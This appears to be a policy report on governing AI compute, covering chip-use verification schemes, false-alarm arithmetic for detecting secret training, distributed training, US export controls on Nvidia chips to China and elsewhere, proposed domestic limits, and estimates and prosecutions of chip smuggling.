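Shavit estimated that monitoring would take 232,000 chip inspections a year worldwide, or about 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Companies had bought about two-thirds of that total capacity by the end of 2025, and sales have grown since, so the world has probably passed it already.

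The scheme also has unsolved problems. AI chips can also run climate models, and Shavit had no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish the two uses, so some chips would have to be exempt. Owners with unlimited access to a chip may be able to defeat its firmware, so inspectors would look for physical damage. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

### Checking work without revealing it

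Developers will not hand their data and models to a rival government, so later designs aim to let an inspector check the work without seeing them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to adapt a model it keeps secret. The company records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of the model's layers, and the customer can pick any block and training step to check. A protected part of a processor then repeats that piece of work and compares the results. A regulator could use the same idea, but would also have to make sure the company had recorded all its work.

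*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would hash all data passing through, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it in a secure facility. A secret training run would be of little use if its owner couldn't get the model out undetected. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built a demonstration device, but they expect development to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

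In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six largely independent layers of checks: security features on chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but they warn that people could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart add that repeating work requires a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about one version of the separate guard processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

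### A thousand false alarms

Rare violations make even a good test produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a group of cloud companies has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are breaking the rules. A test that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers gives:

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about one in a hundred of the 1,010 alarms is genuine. If each took an investigator two days to check, they would occupy about nine people for a year, and the test would have to run more than once. The published error rates are for samples lasting seconds or minutes, so a customer monitored for a month has thousands of chances to set off a false alarm. The provider would have to require a sustained pattern before flagging anyone.

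Testing only large customers reduces false alarms the most. If 500 of the 100,000 customers rent enough chips to train a large model, and all ten violators are among them, the same test gives about five false alarms and ten correct ones. A second test can also help, but only if its errors differ from the first test's. Batch jobs that look like training in the power readings may well look like it in the chip telemetry too, in which case both tests would flag the same innocent customer.

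The right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on who is using the test. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud provider would rather not bother honest customers. Either can adjust the alarm threshold without rebuilding the classifier.

### Who investigates

The provider is best placed to make the first enquiry, because it can ask the customer for an explanation and compare the answer with its own records. This should resolve most alarms. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers should often withhold such records from the government unless they find a violation or receive a lawful request. Regulators might require a report on every very large training run. The regulator would then investigate the developer, using legal powers that a cloud company lacks.

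This arrangement fails when the provider and the customer are the same company. Google trains its models on its own chips, so a Google employee would decide whether an alarm about Google's own computing use was worth reporting. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the rules to such companies' internal work too, but someone outside the company still has to check that it follows them.

Confidentiality limits what anyone should collect. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models, and similar techniques have reconstructed users' text. A probe that takes ten million readings a second could therefore be used for espionage. But their classifier was almost as accurate when they kept only one reading in 256, so a regulator could require a sensor that takes far fewer readings. Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry that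 involves no access to code, training data or weights.

A monitor could also analyse its readings locally and report only the alarms. Baker and colleagues recommend further safeguards, such as limiting oversight to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The approval requirement matters most for devices that can switch chips off as well as monitor them.

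### Work split among providers or sites

Monitoring only large customers can miss a large training run that is spread across several providers. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten providers can pass 10^25 operations in 60 days without giving any one of them a reason to report it.

Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Newer training methods let separate groups of chips work for longer before they combine their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that this makes splitting a run among providers significantly more feasible, though it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try. It also concludes that detection would probably be difficult unless providers share information. Egan and Heim proposed such sharing in 2023, along with government investigations and spot checks. Each provider would also have to identify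 training on its own machines, because otherwise the shared total of chip-hours would include a lot of ordinary inference.

When a developer owns its chips, there is no cloud provider to ask about how they are used. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training spread over separate sites connected by ordinary internet service, each with no more computing power than the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Within the two years that the simulation allows, just two such sites could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, dozens could pass the European threshold of 10^25, and thousands could reach 10^26.

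The cost rises steeply with scale. At 10^25 operations, the hardware would cost about three times as much as a single cluster. At 10^26 it would cost billions of dollars, and much of the computing would be wasted. Rahman estimates that the resulting model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a single cluster. Two years is also a long time to keep a training run secret. The figures for the largest runs are uncertain, because the biggest real run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth of 10^26.

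Rahman expects capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic to help little, and favours chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, inspections and financial investigation. Rahman also recommends registering clusters by their total memory as well as their computing power, since a site with little memory can hold only a small model. Chip tracking is especially useful against a run scattered across sites, because such a run wastes computing power and so needs more chips than a single cluster would. The developer has to get all of those chips without appearing in the registry.

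## Limits on who may buy which chips

Purchase limits apply before a chip is sold, while registries, reports and monitors deal with chips that somebody already has. American export control is the most developed system of such limits, and it governs sales abroad. No American law in force limits how many advanced chips a company may buy and use at home.

### Inputs and outcomes

A purchase limit depends on the grade of the chip, the buyer and the quantity. A sale may be unrestricted, allowed under conditions or refused. In the United States, conditions usually come with a licence, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. A presumption of approval means that BIS grants the licence unless it finds a problem, while a presumption of denial means that it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. In "case by case" review, BIS starts with no presumption either way.

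American rules treated some typical sales like this in early December 2026:

| Chip | Buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | A company in China | Refusal presumed |
| H200 | A civilian company in China | Case by case, with conditions and a volume limit |
| H200 | The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Refusal presumed |
| H100 | A Malaysian company | Licence required |
| H100 | An American company's data centre in Malaysia | No licence, but the seller must report the shipment |
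| H100 | A German company | No licence |
| H100 | A company in Texas | Export rules don't apply |

The table assumes that the buyer won't rent the chips to Chinese companies on a large scale, which requires a separate licence. The quantity bought matters only for H200s going to China. BIS once planned to make quantity matter in most of the world through the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced the rule.

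### What makes a buyer acceptable

Officials judge a buyer by its country, its headquarters and ultimate parent, its intended use of the chips, the security of its site, and its record of compliance.

The destination country is the simplest test, because the address is on the shipping papers. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. These number more than 20 and include China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters also need licences to send the best chips to a wider group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

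A rule based only on the destination country would let a Chinese company buy chips through a subsidiary in Thailand. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have therefore needed a licence for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau. This applies to any destination outside the United States, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Virginia from buying H100s there.

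For a year, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it into a new worldwide licence requirement, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the test had applied throughout. The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they had, until further notice.

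The end-use test bars chips for weapons programmes and military intelligence, among other things. It is hard to apply because the same chip can serve a hospital or a missile designer, and the seller has to rely largely on the buyer's word. Site security matters because thieves can steal chips, or the models on them, from an honest buyer. A compliance record shows whether a company has kept its promises before, but new companies don't have one. A strict test would therefore turn away many honest start-ups along with smugglers' shell companies, which are usually new.

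### How the rules changed

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips, the computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to keep China's armed forces and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the performance limits, extended the licence requirements to more countries and added the headquarters test.

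The Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it halted sales to China of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. Three months later it told Nvidia that sales could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December, President Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory.

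### H200s for China

BIS put the H200 decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. To get a case-by-case review, the exporter must certify a list of facts about the sale.

Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the United States has enough supply and that the sale won't delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for Americans. The capacity condition is hard to check. The H200 and the B200 use closely related TSMC manufacturing processes, so an official could argue that every H200 takes up capacity that might have gone to a newer chip.

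There is also a volume limit, which works as a running total:

computing power exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of computing power shipped to American customers, for the same chip

If Nvidia had shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers since the chip's launch, it could export up to 500,000 to China. The allowance grows only while American customers keep buying H200s, so it will stop growing once they switch to newer chips. AMD's MI325X has a separate allowance.

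Other conditions apply to the buyer, which can't be a military user or appear on BIS's list of barred companies. It must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out the chips also can't transfer the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. This restricts where a model can go after training, which a chip registry can't do, but weights are a file, and it is unclear how BIS would detect a copy.

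The Bureau of Industry and Security limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia therefore can't use the policy to sell a new chip designed just for China, as the A800 and H20 were. The policy also covers only exports from the United States. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States first, where a laboratory tests a sample and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

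Under the policy, a Chinese company can apply for H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou and get a case-by-case review. BIS will presumably refuse the same chips for that company's data centre in Malaysia, even though the Malaysian site would be easier for American officials to visit. But refusing such sales stops Chinese companies from building a second fleet of chips abroad.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. That is few enough for officials to read each one closely, but a single application can cover a great many chips.

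### China's own approvals

An American licence does not guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government also decides which of its companies may buy American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

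The Chinese government has treated the H200 less strictly. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the government had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, with conditions still under discussion. According to earlier reports, companies would have to explain why Chinese chips could not meet their needs.

Chinese officials use the same information as American officials when approving chip purchases, but they check whether the buyer really needs a foreign product, while American officials check whether the buyer is too dangerous to supply. A purchase goes ahead only if both governments approve it. Loosening American export rules therefore may not increase sales, and Chinese officials can refuse imports whenever Huawei has enough chips to offer.

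### Approved data centres

BIS can also approve a buyer once, instead of reviewing each shipment. Its validated end-user programme lets an approved foreign company receive certain goods under a general authorisation. BIS opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, except those in arms-embargoed countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that a data centre must meet the programme's physical and cybersecurity standards before it receives any chips. Its host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

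Admission to the programme depends partly on an applicant's past compliance, and applicants must agree to let American officials visit. BIS can withdraw its approval, so an operator that plans to buy more chips has a strong reason to keep its promises. Qualifying is worth the work for a company that expects dozens of shipments, but a university that wants two servers would find a single licence easier.

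### The five countries

The November 2026 rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The rule exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent, apparently because BIS assumes they are less likely to pass chips on, or at least easier to punish if they do. A company from Japan or Germany needs a licence to buy chips for its data centre in Singapore, even though it could buy the same chips at home without one.

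The same rule formally rescinded the much larger scheme it replaced, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for exports to every country.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It is the most comprehensive set of limits on chip purchases that any government has written. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes it as possibly the boldest use of technology as a tool of foreign policy in modern times.

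The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed judging each export of advanced chips by its destination, its quantity and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. BIS reasoned that every export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to an ally with good controls, and that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. But it also recognized that foreign companies needed many chips to make good use of AI, and that American developers needed some large clusters abroad.

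The rule sorted countries into three groups, often called tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, whose companies could buy with few restrictions. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, where BIS would continue to presume refusal. Everyone else was in the middle, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts it, and faced limits on quantity:

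| Buyer in the middle tier | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer with a small order | 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence | 1,700 |
| All ordinary buyers in one country | 790,000,000 TPP over 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government signed an agreement with Washington | Twice as much | 100,000 |
| A company with "national" approval, in one country | 5,064,000,000 TPP by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
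| A company with "universal" approval, in one country | 7% of its worldwide computing power | 70,000 if it had 1,000,000 |

Only companies headquartered in the top tier could get universal approval, and they could place at most 25% of their computing power outside that tier. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* points out that a company could place 21% of its computing power in just three middle-tier countries, at 7% each, leaving only 4% for all the others. It expects companies to favour large markets such as India and Brazil and leave smaller countries short of computing power.

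Under the cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents per country, a middle-tier country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months at 40% of peak speed. The resulting model would have been large by the standards of early 2025. But the cap was only about 3% of what OpenAI alone was using by the end of 2025, and a country limited to it would have fallen further behind each year.

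The limits were set in total processing performance (TPP), so they allowed fewer chips as chips improved. A country's allowance of 790 million TPP would have covered 50,000 H100s but only about 22,000 B200s. This is a better design than counting chips, but BIS would have had to keep a running total for every country, and a single large buyer could have used up its country's allowance before anyone else applied.

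Critics objected most to the middle tier. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule implied a two-tier world order and might have the opposite of its intended effect. The tiers divided the European Union, with Germany and France in the top tier and Poland, Austria and Portugal in the middle. Brookings argued that the caps would greatly shrink the market for American chips. The counter-argument is that a buyer refused an H100 in 2025 had few alternatives, since Huawei made far fewer chips than Nvidia and had Chinese customers to supply first.

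BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody knows whether the caps would have worked. The Trump administration said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The formal rescission in November 2026 also removed the rule's control on the weights of advanced models. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the rule: an exception for shipping chips during manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

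In March 2026 Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the administration was considering another worldwide scheme. The draft would have required American approval for nearly all exports of AI chips, with lighter checks for small orders. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government might have had to offer security guarantees or invest in American data centres. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from White House review later that month. The licence requirement for five countries followed in November and has no published limit on quantity.

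### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS can change nearly all these rules without asking Congress, as it showed with the H20 and the H200. The AI Overwatch Act would limit that freedom. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, as the administration prepared to license H200 sales. The first draft would have required the government to notify Congress before selling an adversary any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Lawmakers would have had 30 days to object.

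The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) compares congressional review of chip sales with Congress's power to review arms sales, which dates from 1976. The comparison suggests that the check would be weak, because Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a resolution under that law. The president can veto such a resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A review would still make each sale public and slow it down.

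The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. By then the bill also included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, to China (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got his version into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The Chinese government denounced the defence bill's chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

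The final defence bill, which also contains the Chip Security Act, shortens the ban to at least 18 months and applies it to exports of the most advanced chips to all "countries of concern". Before approving licences for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break existing controls on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) adds that the department could not give blanket approvals.

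These conditions closely resemble the January rule's, but the Act would have the department certify the facts to Congress, whereas the January rule has Nvidia certify them to BIS. Officials would therefore have to answer for a false statement themselves.

Congress had not passed the Act as of 9 December 2026, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang's Senate testimony the week before had increased support in both parties for stricter controls. If the Act passes, no president could allow Blackwell sales to China during the ban without going back to Congress. Supporters consider this constraint the purpose of the Act, because the US can't recall chips that have reached China if the policy changes again. But the ban would prevent a president from offering the chips in a negotiation.

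### Limits at home

A domestic limit would restrict what an American company may buy or hold in the United States, and it would need a different legal basis from export control.

Congress has come closest to such a limit with Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other adversaries. It passed the Senate in 2025, but Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove it from that year's defence bill. The January 2026 rule then adopted much of the idea through its conditions on American supply, but neither measure limits how many chips an American buyer can have.

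Proposals for real domestic limits come mostly from people worried about dangerous AI. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law would have required permits for the riskiest AI development, as well as reports of chip purchases. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further by requiring anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep them at a monitored site. No country has adopted either proposal.

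The main argument for a domestic licence is that export controls don't restrict American developers, who have most of the computing power and would probably be the first to build a dangerous system. A licence would let officials set safety and security conditions before a developer had the hardware. The requirement could also be limited to very few companies. With a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, at most about 63 owners worldwide could have needed a licence at the end of 2025.

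A limit on who may own chips would miss developers that rent them, such as OpenAI, so the licence would have to cover large users as well. Officials would gain the power to decide which companies could compete in AI. They might use it to favour political allies, and large companies could lobby for conditions that their smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet. Officials would also find it hard to justify refusing a licence before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

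Some American states have passed or considered laws against such limits. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws for states, has published a version. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures.

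The test in these laws resembles the one American courts apply to limits on fundamental rights, and few restrictions pass it. A Montana cap on how many chips a company could own would probably fail, but a law that only made owners report their chips would have a better chance because it would not stop them from owning or using anything. States can't override valid federal law, so Montana's right to compute would not block a federal licence or affect export controls. It mainly prevents the state and its cities from imposing restrictions before the federal government does.

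### How much delay the limits buy

Supporters of export limits argue above all that they delay rivals. A rough estimate is:

delay = doubling time × log2(leader's computing power ÷ rival's computing power)

With the six-month doubling time that Sastry and colleagues report, a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power is two doublings, or one year, behind. Buying enough H200s to double its capacity would cut that gap to six months.

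The formula is based on computing power alone. A rival can catch up faster with better algorithms or by training on the answers of the leader's models. It may catch up more slowly if it uses new chips to serve customers instead of training. If both sides' computing power grows at the same rate, the delay stays at a year. Limits have to keep working just to preserve that delay, and they lengthen it only if they slow the rival's growth.

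The 400,000 H200s that China reportedly approved in January 2026 would equal about nine months of Huawei's output at the previous quarter's rate. This is good evidence that banning H200s would slow Chinese developers considerably, at least until Chinese factories produced much more.

### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long argued for looser controls. The controls cost Nvidia money, but the amount has become small relative to its sales. When the government halted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it couldn't sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. By November 2026, its data-centre revenue in a single quarter was about thirteen times that loss in sales. The H20 halt was unusually costly because Nvidia had designed the chip for China. Nvidia can sell H200s that don't go to China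 to other buyers, as long as demand exceeds supply.

A stronger objection is that the limits help Huawei in the long term. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei's engineers more money and more customers to learn from. Chinese programmers also learn to write software for Huawei's chips and may never return to Nvidia's. On this view, the United States should sell China chips good enough to keep it dependent on American chips.

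China's own policy weakens the case for selling it American chips. Its government steered buyers towards Chinese chips even when the United States allowed Nvidia to sell to them. If Beijing approves imports only where Chinese chips fall short, American sales would give Chinese developers more computing power without taking many customers from Huawei or making those developers dependent on American chips for long.

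### Who gains from approval

Approval systems also tend to concentrate computing power in companies that already have a lot of it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an approved American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than all the country's ordinary buyers together were allowed. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute could all have hired the lawyers and security staff that approval required.

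The November 2026 rule has a similar effect. Microsoft can send 20,000 chips to its own data centre in Malaysia if the seller files a report, while a Malaysian university needs a licence for a single H100 server. The rule may reduce smuggling, because Microsoft has far more to lose from a violation than a small reseller. It also makes Malaysians more likely to rent chips from American companies than to own them, which benefits American industry and could give governments another reason to support Chinese suppliers.

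BIS could reduce the burden on small buyers by bringing back the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders. A university buying a server or a start-up buying a thousand chips would then not need a licence. But a smuggler could use the same allowance by ordering through several small companies, each staying slightly below the limit of 1,700 H100s a year.

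## What chip smuggling shows about enforcement

Since October 2022 the United States has limited who may buy advanced chips, but it has not kept a registry of where the chips go. The number of chips smuggled to China is therefore the best available test of how well such limits work without one. Nobody knows that number, but researchers have estimated it, and prosecutors have described several schemes in enough detail to show which records failed.

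### Estimates of the number smuggled

In June 2025, CNAS published an early estimate of chip smuggling based on many simulations of two kinds of scheme. In one, shell companies buy small lots, and in the other, real cloud companies buy in bulk and send on some of the chips. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares both with its own, higher estimate.

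| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Tavenner doesn't name a source for the figure of more than 450,000 chips, but the source is probably Epoch AI's figure of 466,000. Zakaria's figure of 452,000 measures computing power, not the number of chips, although it is numerically closer.

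Epoch AI's median would make smuggled chips about a third of China's computing power. By its reckoning, China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so the share is:

660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35%

Epoch AI's range implies a share of about 20% to 57%. CNAS's median estimates for 2024 alone were lower, at 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year and 6% of the inference capacity, but the training share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%.

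### Why the known cases are a minimum

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that: servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro (141,000) and chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (111,000). Epoch AI doubts that all of these reached China. Counting three-quarters of the first case and half of the second, which are the midpoints of its assumptions, leaves about 190,000. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light:

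190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation of this side gives a median of 530,000. The estimate depends most on the detection rate. The same calculation would give 190,000 if 80% of smuggling were detected and 1.5 million if only 10% were. Nobody has measured the rate. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates it uses for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

Known cases leave out schemes that nobody noticed and investigations that are still secret. BIS had stopped shipments to the front company in the Super Micro case long before the case became public. Even so, the 282,000 figure is not a strict minimum, because most of it consists of unproven allegations.

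Epoch AI's other method starts with sellers in China, where trading the chips is legal and brokers can advertise. It multiplies the number of brokers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid brokers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the final estimate blends the two methods. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, more so than the agreement among the three research groups, because Epoch AI and Zakaria both borrowed from CNAS.

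Customs records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap supports the estimates but doesn't prove them, because two countries' customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

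### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly gave the manufacturer false papers naming that company as the end user, then had the servers sent on to China without a licence.

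The company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors specify only that at least $510 million worth went to China, between late April and mid-May 2025.

The record of the first sale therefore named a false end user, and the transfer that followed went unrecorded. Inspections should have exposed both. Prosecutors say the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and reused some for a visit by the Commerce Department.

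Officials had reason to expect this. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that smugglers were putting copied serial numbers on other servers before inspections. The Commerce Department's visit came about a year after that report.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Liaw, who is awaiting trial, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang is still at large.

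### Four hundred chips from Florida

The second case is much smaller. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people living in the United States. They allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that did no property business, and one defendant ran the electronics firm that supplied the chips. Prosecutors allege that the group exported 400 A100s to China, equivalent to 126 H100s in Epoch AI's table. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments.

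In this case, the records ended with an American buyer. The first sale did not require an export licence because, according to those records, the chips never left the country.

### The allegations about Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Some of the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, may have been in storage or in transit. In Epoch AI's model, the number of them that went to China ranges from none to all.

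On 8 December 2026 prosecutors expanded the Super Micro case by charging a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, with using his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). This seems to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). No court has tested the allegation, Shao is a fugitive, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part.

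Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the front company in the Super Micro case as separate in its April estimate. If both cases involve some of the same servers, Epoch AI counted those servers twice.

### How BIS enforces the limits now

Officials use hidden trackers as well as tips, trade data and end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers. In August 2025 Reuters reported that officials had placed location devices in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers that they considered at high risk of diversion. A tracker can provide strong evidence against a smuggler, but only if someone already suspects the shipment.

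Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that its staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) gives the current size of the enforcement unit, and *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the figures for the whole agency.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
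| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The enforcement unit's yearly budget is about a twentieth of what the front company in the Super Micro case spent on servers. Congress may not grant the full increase. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $303 million for 2026, and the agency received about three-quarters of that. Money alone may not be enough, since GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted an agency-wide one in 2016.

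Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the three large settlements that Kessler listed concerned chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics, so they are weak evidence of pressure on AI chip smugglers. Criminal cases are better evidence. For example, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in the autumn of 2026 federal agents arrested a California business owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers.

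Powers (2026) says in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department stresses enforcement while engaging less with industry. BIS could lose some tips as a result, because an honest distributor is often the first to notice a strange order. CNAS proposes paying informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. CNAS calculates that the SEC's programme has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

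### Which instruments would have caught them

Nobody has tested the other instruments against these cases, so the answers here are analysis based on what prosecutors and reporters have described.

| | Transfer reports | Location checks | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Would show a suspicious total, but miss the onward shipment | Probably, if silent chips had to be explained | Only if done by someone outside the seller |
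| Florida chips | Only if domestic sales counted | Unlikely | Probably, with an honest seller |
| Megaspeed (alleged) | Would reveal a gap, but not its cause | Would help explain the gap | Uncertain |

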